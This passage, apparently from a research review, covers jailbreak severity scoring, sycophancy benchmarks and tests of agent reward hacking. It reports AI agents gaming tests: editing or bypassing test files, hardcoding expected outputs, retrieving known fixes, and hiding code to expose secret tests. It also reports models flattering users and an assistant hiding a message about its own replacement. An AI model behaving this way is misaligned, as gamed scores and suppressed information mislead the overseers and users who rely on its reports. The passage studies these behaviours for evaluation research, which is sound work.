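where V is the share of tested vendors affected and M the share of models. R is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique, and F is the average fidelity of the outputs. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity. It scores 6.95. Most of the formula measures how widely a technique works, and nothing in it measures whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

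That question comes first in the draft scale that Anthropic published in summer 2026, when it restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model after a suspension. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. A rating combines scores on four axes:

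1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score drops if an expert has to pick the few good outputs from many bad ones.
2. Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
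3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, whereas the first axis concerns expertise in cybersecurity.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

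The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise but not lower this level, for example when no fix is likely soon or when the jailbreak is more dangerous combined with another. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

Suppose a fictional framing posted on a public forum gets models to explain software flaws that they should refuse to discuss. It works on many types of flaw and requires no skill, but every flaw it reveals is an old one that ordinary scanners already detect. The technique would rate as severe on the last three axes, but it gives the attacker nothing new, so its overall rating is CJS-0. If the same framing affects four of 0DIN's five vendors and eight of the ten models, adapts to all three subjects and has 90% fidelity, 0DIN's formula gives it 8.9 out of 10.

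0DIN's score describes how well the technique gets past safeguards, while Anthropic's describes how much an attacker gains by it. If the framing later led a stronger model to find serious flaws that no other available tool could find, its capability gain would rise to the top of the axis and its overall level would rise sharply, even though the technique was the same.

Severity can also fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same output today would add no capability, since every scanner detects the flaw. A severity rating therefore needs to state the date and the model. A low rating can also mislead readers about the safeguards, because a technique that is harmless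 on one model may still work on a more capable successor.

Because discoverability affects the rating, a jailbreak can be rated lower if the researcher keeps it confidential than if the researcher publishes it. The lower rating makes sense as an estimate of immediate danger, but it could also make the finding look less urgent to the company that has to fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors write that developers listen to reports but contest their severity and set their own timetables for responding. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of the largest developers. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level would limit a developer's discretion somewhat, although the developer could still dispute the four scores behind that level.

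An industry-wide scale might reduce such disputes. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system rates a jailbreak on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes. The Forum's members already had a reason to want a common scale, because they had agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). With a shared rating, a company could judge how urgent another company's report was without first working out what the sender meant by "severe".

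### Whether the classes predict which defences work

The class of a new jailbreak is a weak predictor of how well it will work. Hong and colleagues tested 20 single-turn attacks on 11 models with nine defences, using 100 harmful requests. Among the models whose weights they could access, safeguards were more effective against attacks that disguised the request or split up the task than against other attacks. But some comparisons between classes reversed when the researchers left out a single method. Success also depended on which language model they used to help write the attacks.

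A jailbreak's low success rate may reflect a model's limited ability rather than its defences. Hong and colleagues found that some models failed to carry out requests in a transformed form, which made them look safer than they were. A model that can't decode a cipher, for example, will not give harmful help through it. If mismatched generalisation is the right explanation, a more capable model with the same safety training would be more vulnerable to that disguise, because it would understand the request. Classifying jailbreaks by cause produces this prediction, and developers could act on it by extending refusal training whenever a model gains a new language or type of input.

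Zhou and colleagues also match a defence to every weakness in their table. They derive these matches from their definitions of the weaknesses, so the matches are proposals that need testing. The overlap between labels makes them harder to apply. When an attack has two labels, fixing one weakness should stop it if the attack needs both, but may achieve nothing if either is enough. The labels don't distinguish these cases.

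In Hong and colleagues' tests, some defences made models less useful on harmless tasks, and some turned a previously safe answer into a harmful one. A developer therefore has to test a defence on ordinary requests and on attacks that already failed without it, as well as on the class of attack it is meant to stop.

The subject of a request may matter more than the technique. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Across models, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort. Most classifications by technique or cause leave out the subject and the effort a developer has put into safeguards for it.

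Severity ratings can help a developer decide where to use a defence, but they don't identify which defence will work. Anthropic applies a similar standard in Fable 5's safety classifiers. It aims to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. It treats finding flaws that those models can find as low-risk, though it still blocks many such requests as a precaution. As other models improve, more of this work should count as low-risk, and jailbreaks that enable it should get lower ratings.

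## Scripted tests of sycophancy

The simplest way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same question twice and vary only what the user seems to believe. One version might ask for the capital of Australia, while the other adds "I think it's Sydney". *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses this design because it separates sycophancy from ignorance. A question the model gets wrong in both versions adds equally to both error rates, so the difference between the rates comes from answers that changed when the user stated a belief.

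Researchers can also wait for the model's answer and then object to it. Kim and Khashabi found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models endorsed a counterargument more often when the user raised it as a follow-up than when the prompt presented both arguments together for the model to judge. The argument was the same in both cases, so its quality can't explain the gap.

Both designs date from the first studies of sycophancy. In 2023 Perez and colleagues placed invented user biographies before opinion questions and counted how often the answers matched the views the biographies implied. Sharma and colleagues challenged correct answers with a line such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", a test that *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) still uses. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), the main result from Sharma and colleagues was that even a weakly expressed belief could shift a model's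 answer. The models in the two early studies are long out of date, but most later tests use a version of one design or the other.

### Disputed facts

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) put maths and medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and then disputed their answers. Each rebuttal argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The four types of rebuttal, from weakest to strongest, were a plain objection, a claim to expertise, a supporting argument and a citation.

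The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases, and Fanous and colleagues call all of these changes sycophancy. They call a change from a wrong answer to the right one "progressive" (43.52% of cases) and a change from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive" (14.66%). So in about three quarters of the changes they call sycophancy, the model accepted a valid correction.

The regressive rate is a better measure of harm, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on it when reusing the benchmark. But the two rates add up to the total, so each is a share of all cases. A model can therefore have a low regressive rate because it rarely starts with the right answer and so has few right answers to abandon.

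Fanous and colleagues also report 78.5% "persistence", meaning that the model switched its answer at most once in 78.5% of the chains of rebuttals, compared with a baseline of 50%. This doesn't show that models usually stuck with their errors, because a model that accepted a correct objection and then kept its new answer would also count as persistent.

### Advice without an answer key

Many people ask chatbots about matters that no answer key covers, such as whether they treated a friend badly. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models on this kind of question with four sets of prompts:

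- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which the community had answered with yes.
- 3,777 statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".
- 1,591 conflicts told once by the person the community had cleared and once by the other party.

For the first two sets, Cheng and colleagues compared the models' replies with human replies to the same prompts. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply validated the user, avoided clear guidance or accepted the user's framing. The score is the model's rate minus the human rate. On a sample of 450 replies, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on each measure.

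In response to the requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies (people did so in 22%), avoided direct guidance in 84% (people, 21%) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (people, 60%). The gap was about as large on posts where the community had blamed the writer, averaging 46 percentage points across the three measures. This excess validation may do harm, since Cheng and colleagues found in later experiments, published in *Science*, that it made people less willing to apologise.

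These baselines reflect how strangers reply to each other online. The top-voted comment on a forum for moral verdicts is probably blunter than a friend's or counsellor's reply, so a model can score well above zero without being too kind. Cheng and colleagues call the comparison pragmatic and leave open what the ideal reply would be. They had no human replies to the statements that contained assumptions, so they used a baseline of 50%. Models accepted the assumption 86% of the time.

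The paired conflicts don't need a human baseline. The researchers told each model to answer only whether the narrator was in the wrong, and a model failed if it cleared both narrators. On average, models cleared both in 48% of pairs. GPT-4o wrote the second version of each story. If its versions made the wrongdoer's behaviour sound more reasonable than it had been, the real rate would be lower.

| Model | Extra validation on advice requests, against people (points) | Extra validation of writers the community blamed (points) | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
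|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +52 | −1 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +54 | +45 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | +44 | +45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | +56 | +76 | 40% |
| Average of all 11 | +50 | +50 | 48% |

### Why the rankings conflict

Ye and colleagues cite Gemini's conflicting rankings on SycEval and ELEPHANT as a sign that sycophancy covers several behaviours. Much of the conflict disappears when SycEval's harmful changes are counted separately from its helpful ones. SycEval ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic of three models because it changed its answer in 62.47% of cases, compared with 56.71% for GPT-4o. But only 9.25% of Gemini's cases were regressive, meaning that it changed a right answer to a wrong one. This was the lowest rate of the three, so Gemini does best on both benchmarks if only harmful changes count. The benchmarks also tested different models, Gemini 1.5 Pro in SycEval and the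 smaller 1.5 Flash in ELEPHANT. Gemini's lead on ELEPHANT is also uneven, because it validated users slightly more than the average model did on ordinary requests for advice.

Studies that give several tests to the same models provide better evidence that these behaviours vary independently. *PARROT* (2025) reports that scores on the parts of another benchmark, Syco-bench, correlate with one another at less than 0.3. These parts test whether a model takes the user's side, mirrors their views, judges a claim by who made it, or accepts a delusion.

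In the most detailed comparison, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 short moral scenarios. Each model gave a verdict, the user added one line, and the model answered again. Huang and Zhang then replayed each conversation without that line to find out how often the model would have changed its verdict anyway.

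Some of the lines stated the opposite opinion, and others challenged the verdict without offering one. Different wordings of an opinion ranked the models similarly (average correlation 0.82), as did different wordings of a challenge (0.88), but the correlation between opinions and challenges was −0.01. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose more after the challenge (21.7 points) than after the opinion (13.1). Opus 5's rate hardly changed after either.

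The two rankings were more alike when models had to answer yes or no, with a correlation between 0.34 and 0.65 depending on how Huang and Zhang handled the models' drift towards "no" under pressure. A buyer comparing two chatbots on an "are you sure?" test would therefore learn little about which is more likely to adopt a customer's stated opinion.

### How far a model should move

A user who disagrees may have relevant information, so a model that never changed its view would be ignoring evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how large a change the evidence justifies.

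Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two possible answers, and a user who is right 60% of the time picks the other. If the model's answer is correct, such a user would disagree 40% of the time. If it is wrong, the user would disagree 60% of the time. The model's confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%.

When a moderately reliable user disagrees, the model should lower its confidence slightly, to 73%, and keep its answer. If its confidence falls to 55%, the extra 18 points are sycophancy, but a test that counts changed answers would miss them. If the user is right 90% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to about 31%, and it should change its answer. Whether a changed answer is sycophantic therefore depends on how reliable the user is.

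Testers rarely know how reliable a simulated user is supposed to be. Atwell and colleagues get around this by comparing two prompts, one that attributes a belief to a named third person and one that attributes it to the user. A model has no obvious reason to trust the user more than the other person, so they count any additional shift towards the user as sycophancy. They made this comparison on forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgements and judgements of what is acceptable in different cultures.

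All six models in the results moved further toward the user's opinion than toward a third person's. The difference was small for GPT-4o-mini. If the model had started at 50%, the third person's opinion would have moved it to about 58% and the user's to about 60%. Without the third person for comparison, all ten points would have looked like sycophancy. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, did not respond to the third person's opinion, but the user's would have moved it from 50% to about 76%.

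Atwell and colleagues also measure how far each model ends up from the Bayesian answer, calculated from the model's own probabilities. By this measure sycophancy sometimes helped, because some models reacted too weakly to evidence and the user's opinion happened to push them closer to the right level of confidence. The measure only checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model can score well with estimates that are consistently wrong. The models were also far from consistent before any user gave an opinion, with a typical error of about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the user's opinion barely changed the average.

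In newer models, Huang and Zhang found that a stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's own verdicts were divided than on those where it always gave the same verdict. Some of that difference is reasonable under Bayes' rule. A model that is only 55% sure should drop to 45% after hearing from the user who is right 60% of the time, which is enough to change its answer. Claude Sonnet 5's behavior is harder to defend, because its rate of changed verdicts rose by 17.5 points on scenarios where it had given the same verdict in all 21 earlier trials.

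Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where the right answer is known, to check whether flips corrected errors or introduced them. When given a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, mostly because the objection led it to redo the calculation. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points, and usually showed no new working. A single flip rate would not distinguish between these two behaviours.

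### Longer conversations

A single objection is mild pressure, and some users object repeatedly. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a set of 500 scripted conversations with five turns each. In one setting, the model defends a position in a debate. In the others, the user keeps pressing a stereotype or a question that contains a false assumption. The benchmark records when the model first gives in (Turn of Flip) and how many times it changes position (Number of Flip). A model that gives in on the third turn, recovers on the fourth and gives in again on the fifth has changed position three times.

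*Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (Schessl, 2026) reanalysed SYCON Bench conversations from up to 17 models, most of them now old. The models gave in at some point in 33.8% of debates, 65.9% of conversations with false assumptions and 76.4% of those about stereotypes. Two judge models agreed closely on the debates (0.88 when corrected for chance) but much less on the conversations with false assumptions (0.36), so the 65.9% figure depends heavily on the choice of judge.

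A fixed script also can't respond to what the model says. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) replaces the script with another language model that plays the user for five messages and adapts to each reply. In a typical case, a team lead wants help with a complaint that accuses a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. The tested model fails if it starts to call the delay deliberate just because the user insists. It also fails if it doesn't change its view after the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits doing it on purpose.

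FIGS provides the clearest evidence of how models from late 2026 behave under sustained pressure. Across 390 scenarios, the share with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Five of the eight models failed in about half the scenarios or more. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed them. About a third of the failures were severe enough to change what the reply recommended or to dominate the reply.

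These figures shouldn't be taken as rates for everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidate scenarios for each slot and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. This makes the benchmark harder than a random sample would be, and probably hardest for DeepSeek, one of the eight models tested.

A separate score records whether the model acknowledged what the user was going through, which matters because a cold reply can look like an improvement on a test of sycophancy alone. A system prompt that told models to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%. But its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings and choices rose from 5.5% to 41.8% of the 110 scenarios that tested for this. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making it colder.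 The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it might do less well elsewhere.

Grok did well on FIGS but had the highest rate of coldness under the ordinary prompt, 26.4%. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), language models rated replies about personal and workplace conflicts. Grok 4.20, an earlier version, received moderate to high sycophancy scores, as did DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the lowest. The versions and the tests both differ, so the results don't show whether Grok improved.

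### When someone else pays for the flattery

In most tests of sycophancy, agreeing with the user harms nobody else. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) turns factual questions into bets between the user and a friend, so the friend loses if the model wrongly sides with the user. The test used 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The user held the right answer in half the prompts, and the order of the two claims varied. An unbiased model would declare the user the winner half the time, even if it made some mistakes.

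| How often the model sided with the user | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, named first | 81.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| User right, named last | 83.9% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| User wrong, named first | 2.0% | 4.9% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| User wrong, named last | 4.8% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| Average (unbiased = 50%) | 43.1% | 45.3% | 53.0% | 56.1% |

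GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. All four were more likely to side with the user when the user's claim came last. Putting it last nearly doubled how often Gemini backed a user who was wrong. A sycophancy test that always puts the user's opinion last in the prompt will therefore also measure some preference for whatever came last.

When Ben Natan and Tsur dropped the bet and asked only "am I right?" or "is my friend right?", Claude and Mistral were no longer biased against the user. The researchers suggest that these models overcompensate when flattery would harm someone else, which they call "moral remorse". A simpler explanation is also possible, because the models had to answer "You" or "Friend", and a slight preference for the word "Friend" would produce the same pattern.

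The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The researchers sent every prompt 50 times at a setting that makes a model's replies nearly identical, so the 20,000 answers per model contain little more information than the 100 questions behind them. The design is still useful for checking other tests, because it detects word-order effects that would be mistaken for sycophancy in those tests.

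### The user's wording

In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) took three of ELEPHANT's prompt sets and worded each item in eight ways, without changing the facts of the situation. One version was neutral. In six, the user sounded confident, hesitant or upset, said that other people agreed, asked for reassurance, or invited a different view. The last told the model to judge independently.

On a subset of the statements with unsupported assumptions, models agreed 22 percentage points more often when asked for reassurance than with the neutral wording, and 20 points less often when told to judge independently. On the posts where the community had blamed the writer, models cleared the writer 15 points more often when asked for reassurance, but only 4 points less often when told to judge independently. Expressing distress had less effect than asking for reassurance, at about 5 points on the posts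 and almost none on the statements. Paraphrases of the requests for reassurance and for independence gave similar results.

Huang and colleagues also give each model a sensitivity score. For every item, they take all 28 pairs of the eight wordings and calculate the share in which one reply was sycophantic and the other wasn't. A model that is sycophantic in two of the eight wordings scores 12/28, or 0.43, for that item. The score is zero for a model that is always sycophantic and for one that never is, so it needs to be reported with the ordinary sycophancy rate. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, was sycophantic in 67% of its replies to neutral requests for advice but had a fairly low sensitivity of 0.12, which means its sycophancy was mostly consistent across wordings and didn't depend on encouragement from the user.

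The response format may partly explain the effect of reassurance-seeking on the statements. The models could reply only "agree" or "disagree", so they could not comfort the user while questioning the assumption. All nine models were open-weight, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may respond differently to the same cues.

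## Tests of reward hacking by agents

An agent that cheats can score as well as one that doesn't, so researchers design tasks that make cheating detectable. They can make a task impossible to pass without cheating, hide some of the tests, or plant a loophole and record whether the agent uses it.

### Impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in two established programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. For example, if a function should return 4 for some input, the altered test requires 5. A second version keeps the original test alongside the altered one, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent can pass only by breaking these instructions, so a pass is enough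 to identify a violation without interpreting the agent's code.

On SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, which uses short, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or counting calls so that the same input could produce two answers. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not these other methods. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

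An impossible task shows what a model does when honest work can't succeed, which is an unusual situation. A programmer who finds a wrong test would normally correct it, so editing the test is bad behaviour here mainly because the instructions forbid it. Counting passes also misses agents that try to cheat but fail.

### Held-out tests

Most real tasks are possible, and for these a researcher can compare the tests the agent sees with tests it doesn't. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine those features as a real user would. The reward hacking gap is the visible score minus the held-out score:

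Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

Suppose three agents each build a booking system, with 50 visible and 80 held-out tests.

| Agent | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 of 50 (98%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 23 points |
| B | 45 of 50 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) | 5 points |
| C | 20 of 50 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0 points |

A customer who saw only the visible test results would choose agent A, although agent B's system works better. Agent C built the worst system but has no gap between its visible and held-out scores, so the gap should be reported together with the held-out score.

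In Zhao and colleagues' runs, nearly all agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests and differed only on the held-out ones. Large gaps between the two scores were more common on large tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. On the largest tasks, the gap reached 100 points. One agent that was supposed to build a compiler instead stored the expected results for the test inputs in a 2,900-line table.

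Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming because the held-out tests add no new requirements. But an agent that tries and fails to make two features work together produces the same gap as one that memorises answers.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder with editable tests. They withheld up to ten tests per problem and checked suspicious submissions by hand. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were rough solutions that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed three rough solutions by Claude Code, which passed every test.

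### Judge models and edit detection

Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with two other detectors. One, which flagged any change to the test files, caught six cases on the clearly specified problems, all by Google's Gemini CLI. None of these changes made a wrong program pass. In five cases, the agent had deleted the files after its program passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had changed the test script, but its program also passed the original script.

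The other detector was a judge model that read the problem and the finished program. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as judge missed no known hacks and raised one false alarm. On the nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the task, it missed two known hacks and raised two false alarms. The comparison included only 12 confirmed hacks among 308 submissions, too few to rank the better judges. Bigger projects are also harder to judge. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. This fits Quan and colleagues' finding that detectors miss more hacks in long agent sessions.

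### Loopholes in solvable tasks

Researchers can avoid judging code by planting the loophole themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with text games such as Wordle and Battleship. The agent can also access a small file system alongside each game. In single-player games, it may contain the solution, or source code with a bug that makes winning easier. In two-player games, it contains the opponent's private instructions and a file that can insert text into what the opponent reads. Software records a hack whenever the agent uses one of these.

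Across 12 models, the average hack rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but rates differed greatly between loopholes. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file, yet it exploited the planted bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and opened the solution file in 10%. In a separate experiment with ten consecutive games of Wordle, three models often needed several games to discover the solution file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

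The prompts include an instruction to follow the rules of the game but don't list the files that are off limits. Opening a file out of curiosity therefore counts as hacking, and a weak player could trigger a bug by accident. The repeated use of the exploit in Wordle is harder to explain as curiosity or accident.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether agents take shortcuts in more ordinary work, such as searching server logs or training a small prediction model. The folders were arranged as in common agent benchmarks, with some grading material accessible to the agent. In one run, o3 was asked to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, but it noticed a file of precomputed answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty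 model file.

Thaman's 13 models exploited such shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
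| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero make the most useful comparison because they started from the same pretrained model. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals for their exploit rates are far apart, at 0.1 to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman presents this as strong evidence of an association, but not as proof that reinforcement learning caused the difference, since the rest of the later training differed too.

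The breakdown by type of task is less convincing. Thaman reports V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8% for the four types and treats the agreement between them as further support. The paper describes ten six-step instances of each type. A single exploit in those 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%, so the reported rates don't fit the sample described.

### Gaming outside programming

Coding dominates this research because tests make cheating easy to define. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, most of which involve no code:

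- A customer service agent shares its feedback link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones.
- A data entry agent invents the answer to a task whose description is missing.
- An email assistant hides a message recommending a replacement for the assistant itself.
- A sales agent reaches its quota by recording an invalid sale.
- In two programming settings, one with easy and one with hard problems, the agent passes a test that demands a wrong answer.
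- In one multiple-choice setting, the model picks a wrong answer that it knows the grader will reward.
- In the other, it picks a harmful action that carries a high reward.

The customer service and email settings are scored by comparison, because a single missing link is not proof of reward hacking. If an agent leaves the link out for 30% of angry customers and 5% of friendly ones, its score is 25%. The email score is how much more often the assistant hides the message than it hides a similar message about replacing a Slack assistant.

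Every model gamed at least some of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Sonnet 3.7's low rate is surprising because it stood out for reward hacking on Gabor and colleagues' clearly specified programming problems. A model's low rate on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that its rate will be low on another.

### Telling a model not to cheat

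METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports a 2025 experiment on whether instructions stop o3 from reward hacking. METR added four different instructions to a task about making model training run faster, ran o3 20 times with each, and checked whether the model's first response described a plan to hack. Three of the instructions told o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. The fourth presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that version could be anywhere from about 48 to 85%, so METR could have missed a modest effect. o3 is unlikely to have hacked because it misunderstood what the user wanted. When METR showed it one of its own hacking plans and asked ten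 times whether the plan matched the user's intention, it answered no every time.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication, found hacks in all ten of o3's runs on the training task. Clearer instructions didn't help, but an instruction that described a fuller scenario reduced the hacks to three in ten runs.

Other experiments found much larger effects. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. Besides forbidding cheating, the prompt told the model to look for faulty tests, and to stop and explain when it found one. On SWE-bench, similar wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. When the researchers also let the agent end the task by calling for a human, the rate fell to 9%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

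An instruction seems to work better when it gives the agent an acceptable way to fail. That would partly explain why these results differ from METR's, although the tasks also differed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that offering such an option sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI and xAI models but not by the others. Naming the exact exploit to avoid, which developers can do only if someone has already thought of it, reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low.

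### When cheating distorts the score

Cheating can make measurements of a model's ability almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating:

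| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR tried three ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated, and considers none of the resulting estimates reliable. Counting these runs as failures may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, counting them as successes credits the model for work it didn't do, and excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks.

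The same problem affects benchmarks made from bugs that programmers have already fixed, since the fix may still be in the project's history or on the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max without telling it which had passed. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

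Cursor sells a rival model, Composer 2.5, so it has an interest in showing that Opus's score is inflated. The two figures also suggest that Opus needed far fewer of the fixes than it looked up. It passed about 55% of all tasks after looking up the fix (63% of 87.1%), yet closing the access lowered its score by only 14 points. By a rough calculation, it could still pass about three-quarters of those tasks without the look-up. Some of the 14-point drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet.

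Others have found the same weakness. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes controlled experiments by Zheng and colleagues that isolated four ways of cheating on this benchmark. At Poolside, another AI developer, the score of a model in training rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the rise to project history left in the test environment. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so closing the loopholes wouldn't make the score an accurate measure of skill.

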